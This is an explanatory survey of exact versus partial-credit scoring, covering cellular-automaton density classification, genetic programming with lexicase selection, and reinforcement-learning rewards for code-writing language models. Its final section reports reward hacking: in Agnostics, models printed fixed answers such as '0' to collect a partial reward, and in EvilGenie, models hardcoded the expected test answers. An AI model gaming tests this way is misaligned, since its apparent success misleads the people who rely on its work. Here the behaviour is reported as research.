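Unbiased inputs get harder as the lattice grows because their densities cluster more tightly around one half. The standard deviation of the density is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.041 at N = 149, 0.020 at N = 599 and 0.016 at N = 999. If a rule errs only near one half, more inputs therefore fall in the range where it errs, unless that range shrinks too.

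**The rule may run out of time steps on a larger lattice.** Crutchfield and colleagues increased the step limit with lattice size, but an experimenter who kept the 298 steps used at N = 149 would stop many particle interactions at N = 999 before they finished.

An experimenter can isolate the strategy's effect by using the same densities at every size and increasing the time limit in proportion to N. For example, they can draw densities with a standard deviation of 0.041 and arrange the cells of a 999-cell ring at random. Direct calculation gives the idealised block rule a score of about 0.54 on these inputs, compared with 0.62 at N = 149 and 0.51 on ordinary unbiased inputs at N = 999. So about 0.08 of the rule's drop of 0.11 comes from the strategy and 0.03 from the harder inputs.

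Checking the time limit is simpler. It means running the same rule on the same inputs with twice as many steps, and counting the runs that had not reached a fixed point at the original limit. If the score hardly changes, the time limit was not the problem.

Plotting success against density can also reveal opposite trends that a single score would combine. Mitchell and colleagues plotted these curves for the GKL rule at all three sizes, with a generous limit of 10N steps. As the ring grew, the rule made errors over a narrower range of densities, so it became more reliable at a fixed density some way from one half. But exactly at the threshold, its success rate was lower at N = 599 than at N = 149. By contrast, at a fixed density of 0.45, the idealised block rule is right on 73% of rings of 149 cells but only 12% of rings of 999.

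### Why no rule is perfect

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state cellular automaton with a finite radius correctly classifies every ring of every size. Bušić, Fatès and colleagues (2013) give a shorter proof in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, showing that a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s and so could never reach all 0s or all 1s.

For example, suppose a perfect rule of radius 3 turns some ring of nine cells with five 1s into a ring with six. Joining twenty copies of the original nine cells end to end and adding 21 cells set to 0 gives a ring of 201 cells. Of these, 100 are 1s, so the right answer is all 0s.

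After one step, each copy has six 1s, because most cells have the same neighborhood as in the small ring. Only the three cells at each end of the chain of copies have a different one. Even if all six of those cells become 0, the ring has at least 114 1s, which is a majority. A perfect rule must take any such ring to all 1s. Because the rule depends only on the ring's current state, it does so here too, which is the wrong answer for the ring at the start.

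The same construction works if the rule removes a 1, or if the small ring starts with a minority of 1s. In each case, enough copies let a small local change alter the overall majority. A rule can avoid this only by keeping the number of 1s constant.

Land and Belew's argument applies to radius-3 rules on rings of more than about two dozen cells, so no such rule can classify every input correctly at N = 149 either. But Capcarrere, Sipper and Tomassini (1996) point out in *Two-state, r = 1 Cellular Automaton that Classifies Density* that the theorem does not limit how well an imperfect rule might perform. A score of 0.86 should therefore be judged against the best rule known at the same size and on the same kind of input. A score of 1.00 on 10,000 random inputs would not contradict the theorem, since it would only suggest that the rule fails on fewer than about three inputs in 10,000.

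Bušić and colleagues prove that no probabilistic rule is perfect at every lattice size either, although earlier work had shown that such rules can come as close to perfect as desired.

On an infinite grid, the task is instead to recover the probability with which each cell started as a 1. Bušić and colleagues prove that a simple rule does this in two dimensions for any probability other than one half. Each cell takes the majority state among itself, the cell above and the cell to its right. A majority vote among a cell and its four direct neighbours fails because a two-by-two square of 1s surrounded by 0s never changes. As with the GKL rule, lopsided voting allows isolated patches to disappear.

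Wider connections can make exact success possible at every finite size. Balbi and colleagues describe a network in which one cell computes the majority of the whole ring and every other cell copies its neighbour, which passes the answer along the ring. They also found networks that work without any cell reading all the others, although some cells still read all but two. They do not know whether any solution keeps the number of connections per cell fixed as the network grows.

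### Changing what counts as an answer

Exact success also becomes possible if the ring does not have to end in a uniform state. Capcarrere and colleagues prove this for rule 184, a rule of radius 1 in which each 1 moves one place to the right if the next cell is 0. It never changes the number of 1s. Applied to the nine-cell ring from the first section, which has four 1s, it gives:

- start: 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1
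- step 1: 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
- step 2: 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0

The ring now alternates between 1s and 0s except for one pair of 0s, which shows that 0s were in the majority. Capcarrere and colleagues prove that after N/2 steps (rounded up), a ring of any size alternates except for blocks of two or more cells in the majority state. Moving blocks of 1s and 0s cancel each other when they meet, so only the more common kind remains.

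Under the original scoring, rule 184 would look useless. It doesn't change the density, so it gets the same partial credit as a rule that does nothing (about 0.53 on unbiased inputs at N = 149) and has an exact performance of practically zero. Both scores depend on the required output format as well as on whether the final ring contains the answer.

Researchers dispute whether the new format solves the same problem. Capcarrere and colleagues argue that their output pattern is no more complex than a uniform ring, in the sense that a machine with fixed memory can recognise either. Crutchfield and colleagues reply that the change makes the task significantly easier. An observer cannot read the answer from a single cell in the finished ring, and has to search for a pair of equal neighbours or wait up to N − 1 more steps for such a pair to pass a chosen point.

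A rule that conserves the number of 1s cannot give a perfect uniform answer, but these broader answers require that conservation. *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* (2001) proves that a perfect classifier must keep the density constant and have equal numbers of 0s and 1s in its table. When Capcarrere and colleagues tested all 256 rules of radius 1 with the new output, rule 184 and its mirror image scored 100%. The next two rules produced similar-looking patterns but scored only 60%.

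Fukś's *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* keeps the original output and uses two rules in turn. When N = 149, rule 184 runs for 73 steps, and then every cell switches to three-cell majority voting for 74 steps. Voting alone fails because blocks of both states freeze, but rule 184 has already removed every block of the minority state. The remaining blocks grow by one cell per step on each side until they fill the ring. In the nine-cell example, voting turns the ring into all 0s in four more steps.

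This method is exact at every size, but the switch between rules has to come later on a longer ring. At N = 999, rule 184 has to run for 498 steps before the switch. Crutchfield and colleagues object that this requires a central controller to count the steps. If the cells switched at the time set for 149 cells, the method could fail on a larger ring because blocks of both states might remain.

### Cells with memory

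In *Leveraging Evolutionary Search to Discover Self-Adaptive and Self-Organizing Cellular Automata*, Knoester, Goldsby and Adami (2014) gave each cell 16 hidden bits of memory in addition to its visible state. They evolved small logic circuits to update both, and scored them by exact success. The impossibility proof does not cover these cells because it applies only to cells with two states.

They evolved circuits separately for rings, two-dimensional grids and three-dimensional grids, and then retested them with each dimension up to nine times as long.

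| Lattice | Cells during evolution | Cells in the largest test | Best score on unbiased inputs, training size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 35 | 315 | 86.5% |
| Two-dimensional grid | 49 | 3,969 | 88.4% |
| Three-dimensional grid | 45 | 32,805 | 88.1% |

Knoester and colleagues report that some circuits lost little performance on lattices orders of magnitude larger than those they evolved on. This is notable because the task was much less local on the small grids. In the three-dimensional grid, each cell read 27 of the 45 cells during evolution but only 27 of 32,805 in the largest test. When the researchers held the hidden bits at 0, accuracy at the training size fell by about 0.5 on average, so the circuits depended on memory.

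The size of the improvement over two-state rules is less certain. Knoester and colleagues report that their circuits exceed 95% at some sizes, and they compare this with published scores of 76.9% and 82.3% for rings of 149 cells. Those published scores are for unbiased inputs, but they describe their own scaling-test inputs only as new random configurations. If these included many lopsided densities, the comparison would favour the new circuits.

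Memory also makes unfinished answers harder to interpret. Knoester and colleagues saw some lattices become almost all 1s and then switch entirely to 0s in a single coordinated step. A partial-credit score taken just before that step would have been almost the opposite of the final score.

### Learned automata

In newer work, a small neural network often replaces the lookup table, and training adjusts it gradually to reduce an error. In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) trained such a rule on density classification with rings of 50 cells. The training error is an average over cells, so it gives partial credit. For evaluation, Singh defines both the fraction of correct cells and the fraction of runs in which every cell is correct.

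The comparison across ring sizes, from 20 to 120 cells, uses a third measure, the time until 95% of the cells agree. That time grows with the ring, as expected when information has farther to travel. However, agreement on the wrong answer also counts as consensus, so the measure does not show how accuracy changes with size. Singh also excludes inputs within 0.04 of an even split, which would remove about 99% of unbiased inputs on a ring of 999 cells.

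Xu and Miikkulainen report that an automaton trained to draw spirals on small grids continued the pattern across a 100 × 100 grid. Each part of a spiral depends mostly on what is nearby, so a larger grid mainly needs more steps. Density classification is harder to extend because every cell's answer depends on the whole ring.

Addition lies between these two cases, since a carry can pass through every digit but moves only one place at a time. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained automata to add binary numbers, drawing each bit as a disc of cells on a two-dimensional grid. They tested every possible pair of inputs for exact success. Of thirteen models for 4-bit numbers, eleven got all 256 pairs right and the other two failed on one pair each. Of two models for 8-bit numbers, one failed on 7 of the 65,536 pairs and the other on 6.

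Models trained on numbers of up to three bits also worked on eight-bit numbers, with at least 98% of the output bits correct. An eight-bit sum has only nine output bits, so the inequality from the second section guarantees that at least 82% of the sums were entirely correct. For a ring of 149 cells, 98% partial credit would not guarantee that any output was entirely correct. Models trained on two-bit numbers did worse as the numbers got longer. Zhechev and Walas suggest that three bits are enough because they include a middle position, where the model has to receive a carry and pass it on, but they did not test this directly.

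Time may limit how far these adders can scale. Zhechev and Walas measured a delay of about 3.5 steps for each bit a carry passes through, and trained the models to hold the right answer between steps 64 and 128. At that speed, a carry would need more than 128 steps to cross numbers longer than about 35 bits. Running the models for longer is not a safe remedy, because their answers are not fixed points. In three of the four models they ran for longer, between 2% and 69% of answers were still correct by step 256.

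## How is exact success tested in evolved programs and circuits?

Researchers who evolve programs usually guide the search with partial credit and test for exact success separately. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs, runs each one on a set of test cases and breeds new programs from those with low error. Crossover and mutation act on pieces of code instead of bits.

In his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, John Koza recorded two figures for each program. One was the error summed over all test cases, which the search used to select programs. The other was the number of "hits", the cases that the program got right to within a small tolerance. When the task was to fit a curve to 20 points, a run succeeded only if some program scored 20 hits.

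Total error and the number of hits can rank programs differently. Suppose a point counts as a hit when the error is within 0.01. A program that misses all 20 points by 0.02 has a total error of 0.4 and no hits, while one that is exact on 19 points and misses the last by 1 has a total error of 1 and 19 hits. The search ranks the first program higher because its total error is lower. This may be the better choice if the first program needs only a small change to one constant and the second has the wrong formula.

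A program can therefore be partly right in two ways, by coming close on a single case or by getting only some of the cases right. In density classification, coming close on a ring doesn't count, because every cell must be correct, but a rule that classifies only 86% of rings correctly is still useful. Most programming tasks require a program to be exactly right on every case. *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2014) calls a problem "uncompromising" if a program counts as a solution only when no other program in the search space does better on any test case. By that definition, density classification at N = 149 has no solution among the radius-3 rules. One of the two constant rules is right on any given ring, so a solution would have to be right on every ring, and no rule is.

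### When a run counts as a success

Helmuth and Spector (2015), in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, collected 29 exercises from introductory programming courses, such as finding the median of three numbers or translating a string into pig Latin. They attempted these problems with PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language designed for the purpose. A run succeeds only if it produces a program with zero error on both the training cases, usually 100 to 200, and a separate test set, typically ten times as large. The main result for each problem is the number of successful runs out of 100.

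Partial credit still guides the search. For most numerical answers, the error is the distance from the right number. For printed text, it is usually the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the right one. The choice of error measure can determine whether the search finds a solution at all. In one exercise, the program must print a text with a given number of words on each line. PushGP never solved it with edit distance alone, but succeeded after Helmuth and Spector added separate errors for the number of line breaks and the number of words.

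Several problems in the first suite had become too easy, so Helmuth and Kelly (2021) chose 25 harder ones for a second suite, *PSB2*, and set 200 training cases and 2,000 test cases for each. Each run was limited to 60 million program executions, enough to test 1,000 programs on 200 cases in each of 300 generations. PushGP solved 13 of the 25 problems at least once and averaged about 10 successes per 100 runs across the suite. Helmuth and Kelly recommend the success rate over the average best score because software that passes most of its tests is not good enough.

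### Programs that pass training and fail on new cases

The unseen cases catch programs that have memorised answers or found a shortcut. This table shows five problems from the second suite. The first column of numbers is the published successes divided by the published share of programs that generalised.

| Problem | Programs that passed all 200 training cases | Of these, passed all 2,000 new cases |
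|---|---|---|
| Middle character of a string | 66 | 57 |
| Check the length of a tweet | 42 | 31 |
| Fizz Buzz | 26 | 25 |
| Greatest common divisor | 12 | 8 |
| Distance travelled by a bouncing ball | 2 | 0 |

Over the whole suite, about 90% of the programs that were perfect in training were also perfect on the new cases. The rate was lower on some problems in the first suite. In Super Anagrams, a program must decide whether one string contains all the letters of another, with at least as many copies of each. PushGP found 14 programs that were right on all 200 training cases, but none of them passed the test set. On another problem, where the program must print "small", "large" or nothing depending on the size of a number, at least 25 programs passed training, but only five of them passed the test.

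Ten problems in the first suite had at least ten such failures each. They include all five problems that Helmuth and Spector scored only as right or wrong. Helmuth and Kelly suggest that a program can easily give the right answer for the wrong reason when only two answers are possible. That fits three of the five, which have true-or-false outputs. The other two ask for the median of three numbers and the smallest of four. Their answer is always one of the inputs, so there are again few plausible answers. Helmuth and Spector suggest that such problems need more informative error functions. Scoring each case as right or wrong therefore does not prevent overfitting and may encourage it.

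A larger test set is more likely to reveal rare faults. A program that is wrong on 1% of random inputs has a 13% chance of passing all of 200 random tests, but practically no chance of passing all of 2,000. If it is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, those chances are 82% and 14%.

Some faults affect only one kind of input. The tweet problem sets a limit of 140 characters, and its test inputs have between 0 and 200. If every length is equally likely, a program that fails only at exactly 140 characters has a 37% chance of passing 200 random cases. Both suites therefore add hand-picked edge cases, such as very short inputs, to the random ones used in training.

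### Lexicase selection

Passing every case is the goal, but most methods of choosing parents add up the errors first. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total. Lexicase selection never computes a total. To choose one parent, it does the following:

1. Put the training cases in random order and start with the whole population as candidates.
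2. Keep only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case.
3. Repeat with the next case, and stop when one candidate is left. If several survive the last case, pick one of them at random.

The next parent gets a new random order, so each case has the same chance of coming first. Here is a made-up population of three programs and their errors on four cases:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total error | Chance of selection by lexicase |
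|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2/3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 1/3 |

A tournament among all three always picks B, which gets nothing right, while lexicase never picks it. If case 1 comes first, B drops out and A and C tie, so the next case decides between them. If case 4 comes first, C wins immediately. Together, A and C get all four cases right, and the hope is that a descendant will combine their abilities.

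Lexicase may discard the better starting point. It would reject B even if B had the right method and only added 4 to every answer, an error that one mutation could fix. Lexicase's advantage depends on whether programs that solve part of a problem exactly are better starting points than programs that are slightly wrong everywhere, which has to be tested by experiment.

Lexicase also differs from the exact-success fitness used on cellular automata because it can still use partial credit within a case. If no candidate has an error of 0, it ranks an error of 4 ahead of an error of 10. But it doesn't let small gains on many cases make up for a large loss on one.

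### How much difference it made

Helmuth and colleagues compared lexicase selection with tournament selection, using several tournament sizes. On most problems they also tried implicit fitness sharing, a form of the resource sharing used in the coevolution experiments. The table shows successful runs, using the best tournament size for each of the other methods.

| Problem | Training cases | Runs | Lexicase | Best tournament | Best fitness sharing |
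|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First algebra problem | 27 | 100 | 99 | 7 | 73 |
| Second algebra problem | 27 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 88 |
| 3-bit multiplier | 64 | 100 | 100 | 0 | not run |
| Factorial | 10 | 100 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Word count | 242 | 200 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The algebra problems best separate the two kinds of partial credit. The task is to build a formula from a single operation on the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and each of the 27 possible inputs is scored right or wrong. Near misses get no credit, so the total that guides the tournament is just the number of failed cases. On the first algebra, the tournaments succeeded in at most 7 runs in 100, compared with 99 for lexicase. Exact scoring of each case was not enough, because success on one case could still offset failure on another.

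On the factorial problem, total error is misleading for a simpler reason, which is that the largest answers dominate it. The program must turn each number from 1 to 10 into its factorial, and the last answer is 3,628,800. A program that is right on the first nine inputs but returns 0 for the tenth has a total error of 3,628,800. One that is right only on the tenth and returns 0 for the others has a total error of 409,113, so tournament selection favors it. Lexicase selection compares programs only within a case, so these differences in scale don't affect it.

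Helmuth and colleagues tried to improve tournament selection by rescaling each error $e$ to $e/(e+1)$, which is always below 1. Many of the populations then filled up with programs consisting of one instruction that did nothing. Like the cellular automaton rule that leaves every cell unchanged, such a program returns its input, which is correct for 1 and 2 and wrong for the other eight numbers. Most random programs scored no better, so the search kept these programs even though they were not close to a solution.

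The first benchmark suite gave a similar but less lopsided result. Lexicase solved 22 of the 29 problems at least once, and the other two methods solved 13 each. Lexicase was significantly better than both on eight problems. On the task of replacing spaces with line breaks, for example, it succeeded in 51 runs, compared with 16 for fitness sharing and 8 for tournaments. The exception was finding the smallest of four numbers, where fitness sharing succeeded in 98 runs and lexicase in 81.

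Both comparisons come from the group that developed lexicase selection, and they match the methods by number of program evaluations, not computing time. Lexicase took about twice as long per generation on the algebra problems and at least seven times as long on the multiplier. The extra time is unlikely to explain the multiplier result, because tournament selection failed in all 500 runs across five tournament sizes, although nobody tested it with seven times as many generations.

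Lexicase selection works, but the reason is less certain. On the word-count problem, at least 93% of the programs in a typical population behaved differently from one another after the first ten generations, more than with either of the two methods it was compared with. But variety alone is not enough. On the algebra problems, fitness sharing with tournaments of three had the most varied populations early on, yet it found fewer solutions than fitness sharing with most larger tournaments. The size of the search also matters. An earlier attempt at the 3-bit multiplier found no perfect solution, and Helmuth and colleagues attribute their success partly to a larger population and more generations. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) treats population size and number of generations as "hidden" parameters of lexicase, which has no settings of its own.

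### A nearly correct circuit

The multiplier is an evolved digital circuit. PushGP represents it as a program of logical operations such as "and", "or" and "exclusive or". It takes two 3-bit numbers and must produce their 6-bit product. There are 64 possible input pairs, so the full truth table has 64 × 6 = 384 output bits. The error on each case is the number of wrong bits.

A circuit with one wrong bit in the whole table is 99.7% correct by this measure, but it does not multiply every pair of inputs correctly. If the wrong bit is the leading one in 7 × 7, the circuit gives 17 instead of 49. An error in the last bit would give 48, yet it lowers the score by the same amount. Any larger circuit that used this multiplier would inherit the fault.

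A circuit can also earn high partial credit here without being able to multiply. By direct count, 273 of the 384 correct output bits are 0, so a circuit that always outputs zero gets 71% of the bits right. It also gets 15 of the 64 products exactly right, because a product is zero whenever either input is.

Unlike most programs, a small circuit can be tested on every possible input. With two 3-bit inputs, all 64 pairs serve as training cases, so a circuit with zero error is correct and needs no separate test set. A computer can also easily check the 65,536 combinations of two 8-bit inputs, but two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, too many to test in practice. For circuits that large, designers need a mathematical proof of correctness or must settle for testing a sample, which can miss errors just as the program tests can.

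### Counting solutions or averaging scores

According to Helmuth and colleagues, Sean Luke and Liviu Panait's 2002 paper *Is the Perfect the Enemy of the Good?* warns that counting perfect solutions can mislead when such solutions are unlikely and the aim is a small error. Barrero, R-Moreno and Camacho (2016), in *Improving experimental methods on success rates in Evolutionary Computation*, cite it for the related point that fitness and success rate may not be correlated, so a success rate should not be used as a measure of a population's quality.

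Suppose two methods are each run 100 times. The first finds a perfect program in ten runs and rubbish in the other 90. The second never finds a perfect program but always comes within 2%. The second method has the better average best score, but the first has more successes. The second is better for predicting the output of a wind turbine, since 2% is a good result and the first method usually fails, but it is useless to someone who needs a working multiplier.

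In reply, Helmuth and colleagues accept the argument for problems where a small error has value, but hold that only the number of successes matters when a program that fails any test is useless. Their case is strong because a user can discard failed runs. The success rate, unlike an average score, can be used to calculate how many runs are needed for a given chance of a solution. At the 5.5% success rate that lexicase achieved on the word-count problem, 41 runs give a 90% chance of at least one solution, however bad the others are.

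The reply does not resolve the difficulty with the seven problems in the first suite that none of the three selection methods solved. A success count cannot show whether any method came closer on them. A search reaches the same plateau when every rule in its population scores zero. Average error may help in these cases, provided that nobody treats it as evidence that a solution is near. Density classification falls somewhere between the two positions, and the sensible way to compare methods on it is by the average share of rings that each method's rules get exactly right.

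Success counts also need error margins. Barrero and colleagues treat each run as a coin toss with an unknown chance of success, and advise researchers to publish the number of runs, the number of successes and a confidence interval. They recommend Wilson's method for the interval and advise against the usual textbook formula, which gives 0% to 0% for 0 successes in 100 runs, as if success were impossible. Wilson's method gives 0% to about 4%. On the word-count problem, Wilson's 95% interval is about 3% to 10% for lexicase and 0% to 2% for each tournament size, so lexicase does succeed more often, but how much more often is uncertain.

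### Program search with language models

Language models can now write the candidate programs, and the split between training and test cases is still used. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a system that generates programs and ranks them by their results on the second suite's training cases. Success is measured on the separate test cases. The paper also uses HumanEval-X, a set of programming tasks with no comparable held-out cases, which makes it harder to detect a program that has only fitted the available tests.

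*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) tests genetic programming and language models on the same suite, with 50 or 200 training examples and 2,000 test cases. Most of the exercises come from public websites, so a language model may have been trained on solutions to them, which is not a concern with genetic programming. Unseen test cases show whether a program is correct, but not whether the model memorized it.

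Larger tasks make an all-or-nothing standard harder to apply. In *ProgramBench*, which *SpecFirst* (2026) uses, an agent must rebuild 200 command-line programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent gets each program's documentation and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. The benchmark applies 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program. For a program with the median number of tests, an agent that passes 99% still fails about eight. Passing every test would not prove that the rebuilt program matches the original exactly, because the tests run only about 80% of the original's lines on average.

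Partial success is useful on such tasks. Helmuth and colleagues note that most large applications ship with known bugs. But a pass rate does not measure how serious the failures are. For example, a database that misprints a rare date format and one that loses records could both pass 99% of their tests.

Other searches combine a graded goal with a condition that must be met exactly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 that Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Using fewer multiplications is an improvement only if every entry of the product is still correct, so a procedure that used 47 but got one entry wrong would not be better.

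Combining speed and correctness into one score can reward the wrong program. Suppose a search for faster code multiplies the speed-up by the share of tests passed. A program that runs three times as fast and passes 90% of the tests scores 2.7, and beats a fully correct program that runs twice as fast, which scores 2. If the search instead rejects every program that fails a test and ranks the rest by speed, the correct program wins. This stricter rule may leave no programs to rank at the start, before any candidate passes every test. The search can avoid that problem by starting from a slow program that already works.

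## Does partial credit mislead when language models are trained and scored?

Researchers face the same choice of score when they train a language model to write code. They can reward each program with the share of tests it passes, or with 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In most direct comparisons, partial credit gives the model more feedback without producing better programs. It helps most when the model never writes a fully correct program, because every exact reward is then 0 and the model can't learn from it. When researchers use exact scores to evaluate models, the scores can hide steady improvement.

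### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, often 8 to 16 of them.
2. A computer runs each program on the problem's tests and calculates its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
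4. It adjusts the model so that programs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four programs pass 0, 3, 5 and 9 of ten tests. If the reward is the share of tests passed, step 3 gives them about −1.3, −0.4, +0.2 and +1.5. Under the exact reward, all four get 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

On hard problems, every attempt in a group often fails. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, all 16 programs in a group fail about 85% of the time. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that with exact rewards, every attempt earned the same reward in typically 60% to 70% of groups, including any in which every attempt succeeded. With their own form of partial credit, the figure stayed below 25% for most of training.

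### Teams that rewarded only full success

The research group Agentica and the company Together AI released the coding model DeepCoder-14B-Preview in 2025. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the model earned a reward only if its program passed all of a problem's 15 hardest tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that this strict reward was meant to stop the model from learning tricks, such as printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only the simple cases.

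Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* reports that its model solved 60.6% of problems on a single try on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. The team filtered the training problems by difficulty, which makes an exact reward more practical because it removes problems that the model would always fail.

The same team used a 0-or-1 reward for DeepSWE, an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives simplicity as the reason. The agent's success rate on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% over 200 training steps. Training on two other sets of tasks brought little improvement, and the agent often failed every attempt at a task from those sets.

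These gains show that an exact reward can train a strong model. Testing whether partial credit would have done better requires a comparison in which only the reward differs.

### Comparisons of the two rewards

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with three models, training on 3,521 problems and testing on 403 others. They also tried a second algorithm, RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

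| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, exact reward | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, exact reward | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made no real difference to pass@1 in three of the four settings and lowered it by about two points in the fourth. It lowered pass@16 in all four. Two points is only about eight test problems, so no single result is strong evidence, but the consistent direction of the differences makes an undetected benefit unlikely.

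In the first setting, partial credit sped up early learning, but the model trained with the exact reward caught up. The two trained models solved almost the same training problems. Both solved 2,650, neither solved 774, and they differed on 97. Giving harder tests more weight did not help either.

Partial credit can still be part of a successful training method. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) argues that code which fails only on unusual inputs still contains useful information, and describes a model rewarded on programming problems for the share of tests its code passed. The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 58.5% to 61.6% during reinforcement learning. The training also covered mathematics and used a modified algorithm, so the gain does not show whether rewarding only exact success would have worked better.

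### Why passing more tests can lead away from a solution

Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. They used a stronger model to find a correct solution to each problem, then checked whether one training update based on partial credit made the original model more likely to produce that solution. The update hardly increased the likelihood. The same kind of update had a clearly larger effect when they added a correct program to the group of programs used for training.

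They attribute this to failed programs that give the model conflicting training signals. In one problem, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt divided enormous numbers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to the correct method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The first earned more partial credit, although the second was easier to turn into a solution.

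To see how common this was, they had a language model compare every failed program with the correct solution. It labelled a program helpful if a small fix would make it work, and harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or merely fitted the tests. On 225 of the 392 problems (57%), the update made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

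That figure may be too high, because a program with a different algorithm can also be close to working. The check also used only one correct solution per problem, so it would miss progress towards others. But the final scores didn't improve, as they should have if partial credit had been leading the model to other solutions.

Wang and colleagues point to a different cause, which is that most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in one training set, over 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that their starting model passed each one more than 80% of the time. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones. A program that passes only the easy tests earns 0.90, while one that passes both hard tests and half of the easy ones earns 0.55. Density-uniform inputs have the same weakness late in a search.

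Their method, VeRPO, corrects for this by giving each test less weight when more of the other tests have a similar pass rate. In the example, the 18 easy tests together then count about as much as the two hard ones, so the first program earns 0.50 and the second 0.75. VeRPO also gives extra weight to tests that programs rarely pass, much as resource sharing did for unusual inputs, and adds this partial credit to an exact reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the model has up to four attempts and receives its test results after each.

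| Reward | HumanEval-Plus | BigCodeBench Full | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact only | 91.23 | 60.91 | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Share of tests passed only | 91.69 | 59.45 | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Exact only, with VeRPO's other changes | 91.58 | 61.58 | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Exact plus reweighted partial credit | 93.14 | 62.52 | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

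Rewarding the plain share of tests passed did worse than the exact reward on three of the five benchmarks, while the combined reward did best on all five. Partial credit accounts for only part of the improvement, because VeRPO also gives a larger reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts and drops the division by the standard deviation. On Codeforces, these two changes account for about 3 points of the 8.8-point gain, and the reweighted partial credit accounts for nearly 6.

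### When the model never succeeds

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that partial credit made the difference between total failure and near-perfect success. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building machines that sort robots by their coloured tape, into a programming language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, the starting model never wrote a fully correct program, even with 128 attempts per puzzle.

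As expected, training on the exact reward alone produced no improvement. With partial credit alone, the share of tests passed rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Sun and colleagues then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the exact reward. The share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then climbed to almost 100%.

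The warm-up worked because it produced a few complete successes for the exact reward to reinforce. On a harder family of puzzles it produced none, and the model stayed at zero. Staged scoring of cellular automata could fail in the same way.

Li and colleagues also tried switching to the exact reward after the first 256 of 768 training steps, and got the same pass@1 as with the exact reward throughout. Their model could succeed without a warm-up, since after training on the exact reward alone it could solve about three-quarters of the training problems. Sun and colleagues likewise used only the exact reward to train a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, a task it already sometimes got right. The share of fully correct programs jumped to about 70% near step 200.

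An experimenter can therefore decide whether to use a warm-up by sampling the starting model many times on each problem. If it sometimes succeeds, the exact reward can provide a training signal. If it never does, partial credit is worth trying, but the number of full passes should determine when to switch to the exact reward.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Partial credit is riskier when a program can earn it without attempting the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed every test and 0.2 to those that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The models learned to collect the smaller reward, often by announcing a "draft" and writing a program that only printed a fixed answer such as "0". They scored below the comparison model on two sets of problems, and far below it on one.

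Printing a fixed answer can earn more reward than trying to solve the problem. Suppose a genuine attempt passes every test 5% of the time, gives a wrong answer 65% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its average reward is 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.18, while printing "0" earns 0.20 every time. The fixed answer resembles the cellular automaton rule that changes nothing, except that here the reward moves the model towards it.

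An exact reward removes this shortcut, but it still depends on the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives models opportunities to cheat on programming problems, found that some models wrote the expected test answers directly into their code.

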